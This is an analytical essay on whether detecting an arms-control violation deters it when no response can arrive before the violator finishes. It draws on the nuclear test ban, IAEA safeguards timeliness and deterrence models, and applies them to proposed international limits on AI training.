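# Whether Detecting a Treaty Violation Deters It When No Response Can Come in Time

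## The question of what happens after detection

Arms-control agreements are promises between states to give up certain weapons or activities. Because the parties are often rivals, many of these agreements depend on verification, which means checking whether each party keeps its promise. A government can use satellites, seismometers, inspectors and informants to learn that a rival has cheated. Detection alone does not stop or punish the rival, because other governments have to do that and need time to act.

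A violation here means an act that a treaty forbids and that a state commits in secret to gain a lasting advantage. The hardest case for any treaty is a violation that the violator can finish before anyone can interfere. Discovery then comes too late to stop the gain, so the treaty has to rely on the violator's fear of the consequences. Strategists first worked on this problem for nuclear weapons, and it has returned with proposals to limit AI development.

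### Iklé and the nuclear test ban

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how one country could detect another's secret nuclear tests. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, the American, British, French and Canadian scientists formed a single Western team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania had separate delegations. The experts settled on a network of 170 control posts. They expected it to detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

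The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing and began to negotiate a permanent ban. The talks lasted from late 1958 into early 1962, largely because the two sides could not agree on verification. The Americans wanted inspectors on the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. The Soviets wanted a veto over inspectors' visits. They later dropped that demand but would accept only about three inspections a year, while the Americans asked for twenty. The Americans also disagreed among themselves. Christian Herter, the Secretary of State, would have settled for an "imperfect" system because he thought it would discourage cheating well enough, while conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one. The Kennedy administration came to treat eight to ten inspections a year as enough to deter a violation, which, like the other positions, measured deterrence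 by the chance of getting caught.

Fred Charles Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, thought the measure was incomplete. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) examined how likely the risk of detection was to fail to deter a state that did not also fear consequences outweighing its gains. Iklé brought the argument to a wider readership in January 1961 with *After Detection—What?* (1961), published in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, in which he wrote that detecting violations "is not enough".

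*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes Iklé's central passage. Iklé argues that only the political and military consequences of a detected violation determine whether the violator gains in the end. A treaty party therefore needs the political, legal and military means to react to a violation as well as the technical means to find it. However good the inspectors are, a state will cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

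A violator discourages a reaction by making it look likely to do the injured governments more harm than good. Iklé expected these governments to be open to such pressure, since they might not want to risk long-term policies to answer "an accomplished evasion". A violator circumvents a reaction by arranging to escape the penalty, for instance by exploiting the weaknesses of the international organisation responsible for organising it. A violator who absorbs a reaction suffers the penalty but keeps the gain. Finishing early helps most with absorbing, because the violator already has a secure gain to offset the penalty.

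Later writers often treated the question as rhetorical. Opponents of arms control, as Roberts observes, have used it to argue that treaties between military adversaries are a delusion, and supporters have used it to argue that governments should maintain their treaties as carefully as they negotiate them. Iklé, who later headed the American Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, meant it as a question that could be answered, and his article examined possible penalties, from economic sanctions to rearmament. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examined the question through four historical cases, from the Treaty of Versailles to North Korea.

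Iklé wrote almost solely about the test ban, however, and an opponent who detects a secret test would usually have time to act. A single explosion teaches the violator something about a design, but the violator still has to produce and deploy the weapon before it changes the military balance. Since 1961, treaties have spread to fields where civilian industry already has much of what a violator needs, and Roberts points out that this has made the ways to break out of a treaty more varied.

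Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, supply some algebra that makes Iklé's point exact. They worked at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and they modelled a state that must choose between complying with a treaty and evading it. Let x be the probability that the inspecting side responds if the state evades, and y the probability that it rightly leaves the state alone if the state complies. The state values an evasion that draws no response at 1 and a false accusation at 0. In between lie V3, the value of complying in peace, and V2, the value of an evasion that does draw a response. Comparing the expected values of the two choices, the state complies only if

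x(1 − V2) + yV3 > 1.

If detection is perfect, x and y both equal 1 and the condition reduces to V3 > V2, meaning that a state that gets caught must end up worse off than one that complied. Lippitz and Strait assume that it does, which is why they can write that a perfect detector would virtually ensure deterrence. Iklé asks whether that assumption holds. If the violator finishes before the response takes effect, V2 includes the whole gain from the violation, minus any later penalty. If V2 equals or exceeds V3, no values of x and y can satisfy the full inequality, so better detectors do not help.

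### Completion, detection and response

Whether the violator finishes first depends on three lengths of time. The *completion time* runs from the start of a violation until its gain is secure; nuclear arms control specialists often call it breakout time. The *detection delay* runs from the start of the violation until the other parties detect it. The *response time* runs from detection until their response takes effect, and in that time they must confirm the evidence, persuade allies, choose a measure and carry it out.

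The *response window* is the completion time minus the response time. Detection is timely if it happens within this window, when a response can still take effect before the violator finishes. After that it is late, even if the violator has not finished yet. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, calculates the window in the same way, as the time a lagging country needs to catch up with a halted leader minus the delay in putting a response into effect.

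Suppose a state begins a secret programme that will take four months. Its rivals' monitors are certain to find the programme, and they do so at the end of month 2. The rivals then need one month to check the evidence and agree on what it means, and two more before their measures take effect. Their response arrives at the end of month 5, a month after the programme has finished. For the response to arrive in time, the monitors had to find the programme within a response window of one month (four minus three), but they took two.

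The table changes one figure at a time to show what would have saved the treaty. All figures are in months, and detection is certain in every row.

| Case | Completion time | Response time | Response window | Detection delay | Response takes effect | Detection is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | late |
| Monitors find it sooner | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | timely |
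| Rivals respond faster | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 | timely |
| Violation takes longer | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | timely |
| Violation is very quick | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 | late |

In the bottom row, the response takes longer than the violation, so the window is negative and even an alarm on the first day would come too late. Spending more on sensors cannot solve this problem. The parties can try to respond faster or make the violation take longer. Otherwise, they can only threaten to punish the violator afterwards.

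Response times are easy to underestimate. Khrushchev openly ended the testing moratorium on 1 September 1961, so nobody in Washington had to weigh ambiguous evidence. Kennedy resumed underground tests within about two weeks but, as Burr and Montford note, put off atmospheric tests until the spring of 1962. Political hesitation causes part of such a delay, so response time should include it as well as the time needed for engineering.

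Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimates. A government that believes it can finish in two months may cheat even if the work will take six. Lippitz and Strait stress the violator's perceptions for this reason, and they borrow a list of what the violator has to assess: the likelihood of detection and the likelihood, promptness and severity of the response. They add that evidence is of little concern to the inspected state if it leads to no response.

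A mid-1980s study from SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that a verification system can remain workable only if it is judged by one standard of adequacy, the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response. No system could meet that standard for the bottom row of the table. The standard is reasonable if verification is meant to let the injured side protect itself, but too strict if the prospect of late detection can still deter a violator. Whether it can depends on the kind of deterrence involved.

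### Punishment, denial and prevention

*Grand Strategy* (2025), a primer from the American foreign-policy institute Defense Priorities, distinguishes two main types of deterrence, denial and punishment. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act through the prospect of penalties that others will impose for it, even after it has succeeded. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Prevention, by contrast, makes the violation fail or makes it impossible, whether or not anything has discouraged the violator.

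Car theft, which Swan uses in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* to explain denial, can also illustrate prevention and punishment. A thief who sees a steering lock and walks on is deterred by denial. If a more reckless thief attacks the lock and fails to break it, the lock has prevented the theft without deterring him. Swan also counts cameras as a measure of denial, but a camera that only records doesn't stop anyone from taking the car. It helps the police find the thief later, so a thief who stays away because of it fears punishment. An alarm is harder to classify because its effect depends on how quickly the police respond. If officers arrive within five minutes and the thief needs ten, the alarm serves denial and prevention, but if the thief needs only two, it serves at most to start an investigation.

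Prevention and denial need timely detection when they depend on someone noticing the act and interrupting it, but not when they rely on obstacles. A steering lock works whether or not anyone is watching, and a state that cannot obtain the materials for a weapon will fail to build it even if no inspector learns of the attempt. Obstacles can also slow a violator down, so that a detection that would have come too late may come in time for a response.

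Punishment allows later detection than interruption does. The other parties must eventually find the violation and identify the violator, but they can still impose a penalty after the violation is complete. In the four-month case above, interruption was no longer possible by the end of the first month, but the other parties could still punish the violator in month 2, in month 5, or years later. The difficulty is that the violator must believe, before starting, that the penalty will come and that it will outweigh a gain the violator will already have by then.

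### What an AI agreement might forbid

Proposals for AI agreements concentrate on training, in which computers adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. Training requires compute, which Gan defines as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the amount of compute used in a training run as a rough proxy for risk, so one simple rule would forbid runs above a fixed amount.

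Proposals differ on how high to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a limit. The strictest would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the most permissive would prohibit those above 10^27, a thousand times as many. Two of the proposals would also cap the speed of a computing facility, which gives some idea of how long a run would take to reach the limit. At the highest speed permitted in Anthony Aguirre's 2025 proposal, 10^20 operations a second, a facility would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the proposal's limit of 10^27. Several facilities working together would get there sooner, and so would a hidden one that ignored the cap.

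An agreement might also restrict certain research. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a limit that is safe today may allow a dangerous model in a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten mention research bans as a possible way to slow this decline. Gan's test case, "Plan A" of the AI Futures Project, goes further. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause the development of the most capable models in 2035 and resume it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training is allowed only in audited clusters.

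A training run produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, and copying the files takes a tiny fraction of the effort of training it. A state that has finished a forbidden model can store copies wherever it likes, and neither an embargo nor the destruction of the original data centre would erase them. Inspectors who can watch a state cut up its illegal missiles have no comparable way to confirm that it has deleted every copy of a model.

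Scher and Thiergart propose strong security to keep model weights from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of that data centre so that inspectors can account for the copies in use. These controls suit a developer who has accepted them, but a state that trained its model in secret has already decided to keep inspectors out.

Much of the technical literature is therefore about finding the secret project. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, keeping new chips from going unmonitored, and locating undeclared facilities. They think the search for undeclared facilities is the most likely to fail as dangerous training comes to need less compute. A data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, is mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody tries to hide it. But if a state conceals its sites,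 they cannot rule out hidden facilities with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 such chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten state, among the limitations of their July 2026 survey, that they treat detection as the endpoint and do not specify what response should follow or what kind of response would deter violations. They leave the question of what should trigger a response to later work. Scher and Thiergart likewise put enforcement outside the scope of their report. Both choices are legitimate for work on verification, but neither work gives a response time, which is needed to calculate a response window. A method that reliably finds a hidden data centre within two months might be fast enough for one agreement but too slow to interrupt a violation of another.

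## Deterring a violation and stopping one as separate aims of monitoring

For nearly half a century, nuclear inspectors have had to compare their speed with a violator's. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not secretly use civilian nuclear material to make them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires those states to accept the checks, which the agency calls safeguards.

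States accept safeguards under agreements modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). Paragraph 28 gives safeguards two aims. The first is the "timely detection" of diversion, meaning the removal of a significant amount of nuclear material from peaceful use. The second is to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection".

Late detection can still lead to punishment, but the drafters tied deterrence to early detection and did not claim that late detection deters. They also left their key terms undefined. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), an advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers for these terms in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

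### How the IAEA measures timeliness

A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the IAEA cannot rule out a state making a nuclear explosive. The current IAEA *Safeguards Glossary*, from 2022, sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235). For uranium below 20 percent, which would need further enrichment, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency used the same amounts in 1983. They allow for manufacturing losses, but Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high.

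*Conversion time* is the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state already has the necessary workshops, has practised with substitute metals, and has built and tested the rest of the device. Because the estimate leaves out transport and final assembly, it is slightly shorter than the time such a state would need to complete a bomb after taking the material.

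The glossary's 2001 edition defined *detection time* as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection (the maximum detection delay), and said this limit should roughly match the conversion time. The 2022 edition defines it more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a weapon.

*Detection probability* is the chance that inspectors will notice a diversion of the size they are looking for. They cannot measure everything in a large store, so they take a random sample. Suppose a store holds 100 containers, and a state would have to empty ten to get a significant quantity. If it does, inspectors who open 20 at random have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty. IAEA (1983), a booklet on the aims and limitations of safeguards, gives a target of 90 to 95 percent, with less than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The agency could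 calculate this probability only for its material accounting and had no satisfactory way to include the effect of cameras and seals.

Inspectors can be likely to detect a violation and still detect it late. If they open their 20 containers once a year, they have the same 90 percent chance of finding the loss, but they might find it eleven months after it happened. That chance of detection might worry a state that fears exposure, but such a late discovery would not help anyone interrupt the work.

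The table compares the 2022 conversion times with the detection goals that Cochran quotes from the 2001 edition. The last column shows how long the finished parts could exist before a detection that just met the goal, counting a month as 30 days.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal | Time between finished parts and the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 20–23 days |
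| The same materials in oxides, other compounds, unused mixed fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 9–23 days |
| The same materials in irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 0–2 months |
| Natural uranium or uranium enriched below 20 percent | 3–12 months | 1 year | 0–9 months |

In the first two rows, a state could finish the parts before the inspectors were due to notice anything. In the other two, the inspectors would at best find the diversion just as the state finished. Inspectors may discover a loss sooner than the goal requires, but a state that knows their schedule can take the material the day after a visit.

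Even if the detection goal equaled the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn diverted material into weapon components, other governments would have no time left to respond. If they need ten days or more to respond to a diversion of plutonium metal, they would have to start before the diversion begins.

In 1983 the agency gave low-enriched and natural uranium a single conversion time of about a year, and it aimed to detect a diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within two to three weeks. That was stricter than the later goal of one month but still longer than the seven to ten days the agency thought a state needed to make the metal into bomb parts. Cochran checked this estimate against the Manhattan Project and found it reasonable, because Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

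### Why inspectors could not simply go faster

A complete inventory at a plant that processes plutonium requires the operator to stop production and clean out the equipment, which often takes longer than the seven to ten days a violator would need. According to the 1983 booklet, an operator could manage no more than four such inventories a year, and most were reluctant to accept more than one or two. The agency tried to fill the gaps between inventories with seals, cameras, partial inventories and, at some larger plants, inspectors present at all times.

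Measurement error makes the problem worse. Cochran describes a pilot plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, or 800 kilograms. If the accounts are uncertain by 0.5 to 1 percent, then 4 to 8 kilograms, half to all of a significant quantity, could disappear each year without standing out from ordinary error. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran estimates that a state could take enough plutonium for a bomb from one in about a month without detection.

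An accounting gap may also have an innocent cause, and finding the cause takes time. At a fuel plant in Tokai-mura, Japan, the IAEA could not account for 69 kilograms of plutonium, more than eight significant quantities. The operator took the plant apart and spent two years and $100 million before it could account for all but 10 kilograms, according to Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. A government that held off acting until it had an explanation would have waited at least two years.

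The goals also apply only to material that inspectors know about. Political scientist Patrick Roberts's *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (2012) reviewed the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity. In all four, the IAEA appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals, yet it detected the violation only in North Korea. Until inspectors learned of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, the agency took its task to be checking the sites that governments declared. Roberts adds that the agency rarely met its goals at every facility and lacked the staff to do so. From 1987 to 2010, the number of significant quantities under its watch grew fivefold, while inspectors worked about the same number of days.

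The agency has since moved towards judging each state as a whole instead of applying the same timetable to every facility. In *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*, Larrimore (2012) proposed ways to keep timely detection as an objective in the new system and extend it to undeclared activities. The 2001 edition of the glossary already allowed longer detection times in states where the agency had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. For 2024, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The change makes sense for allocating inspectors, but it relaxes the timetable because of a judgement about a state's past conduct, which inspectors may not be able to revise as quickly as a government can change its plans.

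Inspections in Iran have fallen far behind the detection goals. By mid-November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency's estimate of 440.9 kilograms for Iran's uranium stockpile dates from 13 June 2025, and it cannot establish the stockpile's current size or location (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). Iran had enriched this uranium to as much as 60 percent, and at that level it would contain more than ten significant quantities. The detection goal for such material is one month, but inspectors had been away from the bombed facilities for seventeen months.

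None of this proves that Iran has diverted the uranium. But the institutional response was slow, even though the inspectors' absence was already known. The agency's 35-nation board did not vote to report Iran to the UN Security Council until September 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

### What the IAEA conceded about deterrence

If inspectors cannot reliably warn in time, safeguards must rely heavily on deterrence. The agency's current glossary describes the deterrent effect as "essentially non-quantifiable" but likely to grow with the agency's ability to detect violations. In a 1983 booklet, the agency conceded much of Iklé's argument when it wrote that detection by itself "might not represent a meaningful risk" to a state that did not expect effective sanctions to follow.

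The agency could promise little about those sanctions. Its board can report a breach to the Security Council, demand that the violator correct it, cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment that the agency supplied. It can also suspend the violator's membership privileges, but it cannot physically stop anyone. According to the booklet, a formal finding would probably bring at least some public humiliation, but the actions of individual governments would matter more, and governments are very reluctant to commit to penalties in advance.

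The same booklet relied on deterrence elsewhere without this caution. It described a sudden diversion of several significant quantities as unlikely, partly because the state would know that inspectors would find the loss by the next inventory. For plutonium metal, that inventory could come after the state had finished its bomb, and the agency had already admitted that it could not be certain of the penalties.

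Its other argument is better. The agency hoped to make secret diversion less attractive than the other routes to a bomb. One of these is to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. That notice might provoke economic, political and perhaps military reactions before the state had a weapon. If safeguards push a would-be violator into announcing its plans, the inspectors' timetable matters less because the violator itself gives the warning. The benefit is smaller if the state has prepared everything in advance, since it would then need only a small fraction of the three months to work plutonium metal. Other governments would also have to use the notice period well.

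Many member states cared less about deterrence than about a third purpose, the assurance that nobody was cheating. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, described a growing emphasis on such assurance and a continuing disagreement over how much timeliness mattered. This preference is reasonable for a state that complies, because it wants its compliance confirmed and has no interest in how quickly a violation would be detected. Its neighbours may want to know both whether it is complying and how soon they would learn of a violation.

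### The demand for timely warning

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist who, like Iklé, had worked at RAND, objected to this way of thinking in the 1970s. In an essay reprinted in Sokolski's volume, he argued that to keep civilian nuclear work separate from military work, governments have to detect another state's approach to a bomb early enough to respond, not just detect that it has broken an agreement. He traced the principle to the American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, whose designers thought inspection alone would not work and wanted an international authority to own every dangerous plant.

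Wohlstetter worried most about a state that broke no rule until the last moment. A government could extract plutonium from spent fuel, store it under inspection and describe it as future reactor fuel. Converting plutonium oxide to metal would then take no more than a week in a modest laboratory, which he estimated would cost about $1.4 million. Better inspection would not help, because there would be no diversion to detect until that week. He wanted governments to change the rules to forbid activities that could not give adequate warning.

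Congress wrote a version of this test into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The Act governs American consent when another country wants to reprocess fuel supplied by the United States, which means extracting plutonium from it, or to send such material elsewhere. Officials must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the state could turn the material into a bomb. The wording puts warning ahead of other considerations but does not make it an absolute condition, which left officials some room for judgement.

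Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, describes 1978 to 1996 as a "systematic dismantling" of the timely warning standard, during which the U.S. government gave some trading partners long-term advance consent to reprocessing. Congress's auditors at GAO were less critical in *B-219816* (1988). They found the executive branch's interpretation legally permissible, but saw reason for careful scrutiny where advance consent allowed a state without nuclear weapons to reprocess fuel or receive plutonium.

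Cochran and Henry Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, later applied the test to the IAEA's figures. Cochran observed that the one-month goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium is longer than a cautious estimate of the time needed to make the parts, yet shorter than the time diplomacy needs to stop the programme. In his view, the agency would not even have time for its staff to write a report and its board to send it to the Security Council. A one-week goal would not have helped either. Cochran concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not produce or stockpile these materials.

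Sokolski also proposed that the agency admit that it can monitor some activities but not safeguard them, including those involving plutonium, highly enriched uranium and the plants that produce them. By his account, a state could use a small commercial enrichment plant to make enough highly enriched uranium for a crude bomb in 18 hours to 12 days, depending on the starting material, so even an immediate alarm would usually come too late. Calling such a plant "safeguarded" encourages governments to approve exports and fuel projects in the belief that someone could intervene.

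The IAEA's reply, in effect, is that a state can be deterred from cheating if it sees a substantial risk of exposure and cares about the consequences, even if it is not certain it would be stopped. Sokolski partly agreed. He wanted more monitoring and tighter security for materials he thought could not be safeguarded, mainly to improve the chance of discovering a diversion afterward, and he expected this to help deter one.

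Another point in the agency's favour, noted in the 1983 booklet, is that a crude device is far from a missile warhead, and a few warheads are far from an arsenal. Detection too late to prevent the first bomb may still be early enough to prevent the tenth. How reassuring this is depends on what the violator wants. A state that wants to survive an attack by a powerful neighbour may be satisfied with a few bombs, while one that hopes to match that neighbour would still need years of work, during which it would be exposed.

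The disagreement is mostly about what governments may permit because they expect deterrence to work. Wohlstetter, Cochran and Sokolski can accept that a late alarm discourages some states and still oppose letting a state hold material it could turn into a bomb in a week. Anyone who defends letting a state hold such material has to show that the expected response would deter the state even if it came after the bomb was finished.

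### Effective verification and the size of a violation

The United States chose the stricter aim for its missile treaties with the Soviet Union, where it was easier to achieve. Paul Nitze, a senior arms-control adviser to President Reagan, explained the administration's standard of "effective verification" at the Senate's 1988 hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. If the Soviets exceeded the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect it in time to respond effectively and so deny them the benefit. SIPRI's standard of adequacy from the same decade is almost identical.

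Secretary of State James Baker used Nitze's definition again in 1992, when the Senate considered START, which reduced long-range nuclear forces. He added that monitoring should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk to American security. A few extra missiles would not require an urgent response, but Washington would learn something about Soviet or Russian intentions from a series of small violations.

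Nitze's definition sets a standard for stopping a violator from profiting, but the words "militarily significant" make it much less demanding than it sounds. Inspectors only have to find a violation large enough to matter militarily, not every hidden missile, and between two countries with thousands of warheads that is a large violation. It would take a long time to build and deploy, which leaves a wide response window. The IAEA's booklet applies similar reasoning to plutonium: one significant quantity could have serious political consequences in a state without nuclear weapons, but would hardly matter militarily in a state that already had them.

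The threshold also depends on the forces of the side that might be cheated. In 2010 Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told senators that Russia could not cheat on the New START treaty in a militarily significant way. He cited both the treaty's monitoring and the ability of American forces to survive an attack and adapt. Submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack make a rival's hidden missiles less valuable and give the United States more time to respond. A country without such forces would have to worry about smaller violations, which a rival could finish sooner.

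## When the prospect of later punishment outweighs the gain

If other governments cannot interrupt a violation, they can still threaten to make the violator regret it. The argument that this threat is enough has five premises:

1. Other governments will learn of the violation and attribute it to the right state.
2. The penalty will cost the violator more than the violation gained it.
3. Someone will impose the penalty.
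4. The penalty will last long enough to offset a gain that may itself last for years.
5. The violator foresees all this before starting and cares about the future.

If all five are true, the state does better by complying, even when nobody could stop it from finishing. Each of them is open to doubt, but a severe penalty can make up for some doubt about whether it will come. Simple algebra shows how severe the penalty has to be.

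### The condition for compliance

Count the value of complying as zero. With probability p, other governments respond in time and the violator loses F. With probability 1 − p, it finishes and gains G. Others may still expose and punish it later, with probability q, at a cost to the violator of L. Because a cost that lies years away weighs less than the same cost today, L has to be multiplied by a discount d, a number between 0 and 1. The expected cost of later punishment is therefore qdL, and compliance pays when

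pF + (1 − p)qdL ≥ (1 − p)G.

In the hardest case nobody can respond in time. Then p = 0, and the condition becomes

qdL ≥ G.

Suppose a violation gains a state 10, in whatever units it uses to compare outcomes. The state expects an 80 percent chance of being punished three years after the gain, and it discounts the future at 10 percent a year. Then d is 1/1.1³, or about 0.75, and L must be at least 10/(0.8 × 0.75), or about 16.6, to deter the violation. If the penalty only equaled the gain, the expected loss would be about 6 after discounting, and the state would still expect a net gain of about 4.

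The table gives the smallest penalty that deters for other values of q and other delays, with the same gain and discount rate.

| Chance of later punishment (q) | No delay | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16.1 | 25.9 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 16.6 | 20.1 | 32.4 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 26.6 | 32.2 | 51.9 |
| 0.2 | 50.0 | 66.6 | 80.5 | 129.7 |

Halving the chance of punishment weakens deterrence about as much as adding seven years of delay. Even an 80 percent chance is hard to reach. The criminologist Nagin points out in *Deterrence* that the certainty of criminal punishment is the product of several probabilities, those of arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentencing. For a treaty, someone has to discover the violation, attribute it, persuade other governments and get a penalty imposed. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, q is about 81 percent. If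 each has an 80 percent chance, q is only 41 percent, and the penalty in the example has to rise to 32.5.

Late punishment can help deter a violation even when it is too weak to do so alone. Gan models an AI pause with no later penalty. With the payoffs chosen for illustration, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that the rival answers in time is worth 1.0, and one that succeeds is worth 3.2. So F is 1.5 and G is 0.7, and a country complies if the chance of a timely response is at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32 percent. A later penalty that reduced the expected payoff of a successful advance by 0.35, half the gain, would deter nobody by itself, but it would lower the required chance of a timely response to 19 percent.

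### Whether a finished violation becomes known

Whether others learn of a finished violation depends partly on what the violator does with the result. A government that builds a secret weapon to frighten its rivals has to let them know it exists. But a government could benefit from a forbidden AI model without showing it to anyone, for instance by using it to speed up weapons research or find flaws in a rival's software. Outsiders would see unusually successful research, or software break-ins that they couldn't clearly attribute. If they suspected a hidden model, they would still have to rule out the possibility that permitted models had produced these results.

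Quiet use may be harder to deter than open use even when it gains the violator less. Suppose that open use gains the violator 10 and always leads to punishment, while quiet use gains it 6 and leads to punishment 30 percent of the time. If punishment comes three years later in both cases, deterring open use takes a penalty of 13.3, while deterring quiet use takes 26.6. If governments set the penalty only high enough to deter open use, quiet use would still be worthwhile.

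On the other hand, the violator has to keep the secret for as long as exposure would hurt. Suppose that each year brings a 15 percent chance that someone reveals the programme, and the penalty follows at once. Adding up the discounted chances over all future years gives a qd of 0.15/(0.15 + 0.10), or 0.6, about the same as in the first example. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, qd falls to a third, and the penalty has to be 30.

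Technology could raise or lower that chance. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between tools that help states build a bomb in secret and tools that help others catch them. It assumes that two or three more states might try if detection falls well behind, which raises the cumulative ten-year risk by a little more than a third in the middle of its three scenarios. Because the model assumes these extra attempts, the figure is an estimate of how much weaker deterrence might add to the risk, not evidence that states would respond that way.

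### Whether the violator cares about the future

The leaders who decide whether to violate a treaty may not expect to be in office when the penalty arrives. A president might discount the future at 10 percent a year, see a one-in-four chance each year of losing power, and care nothing about what happens afterwards. To deter this president, the penalty in the first example would have to rise from 16.6 to 39.4. If the president is sure to leave within three years, no penalty is large enough to deter the violation. Few leaders care so little about their country or their reputation, and they may lose an election if the violation is exposed, which brings part of the penalty forward.

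Patience does not always favour compliance either. Gan cites earlier work on conflict in which an advantage won today brings further gains later. Suppose that a violation gains a state 1 every year indefinitely. That stream is worth 10 at a discount rate of 10 percent and 20 at 5 percent. The more patient state gives more weight to a penalty three years away, but the value it places on the lasting gain rises by more. A single penalty therefore has to rise from 16.6 to 28.9, which is why a lasting gain calls for a penalty that also lasts.

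The hardest state to deter is one that expects to lose if it complies. G is the difference between violating and complying, so it includes any disaster the violation would avert. If a government thinks compliance will end in a defeat worth −40 and a violation would be worth 10, G is 50 and the penalty has to be about 83. There may be no penalty that large, since a government that already expects to lose everything has little left for others to threaten.

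Beliefs about the technology matter for the same reason. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states' incentives to join an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading country and the next. They also depend on how strongly each state believes in AI's risks and benefits. A government that fears losing control of a forbidden model will expect to gain less from building it. Other parties can also reduce the temptation by making compliance more rewarding. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, complain that researchers who study punishment often neglect what people lose and gain by obeying the law. In the first example, benefits worth 3 to a state that complies would lower G to 7 and the necessary penalty to 11.6.

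### What research on crime has found

Economists apply much the same condition to crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. If an offence brings income Y and a punishment equivalent to f with probability q, its expected utility is

qU(Y − f) + (1 − q)U(Y),

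where U converts income into utility. Y appears in both terms, so convicted offenders keep the proceeds and then pay for them, much as a state punished late keeps its gain. If utility rises in proportion to income and the alternative is worth nothing, crime stops paying when qf ≥ Y. That is the late-punishment condition without the delay. Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, in *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, extend Becker's model with a discount for delay.

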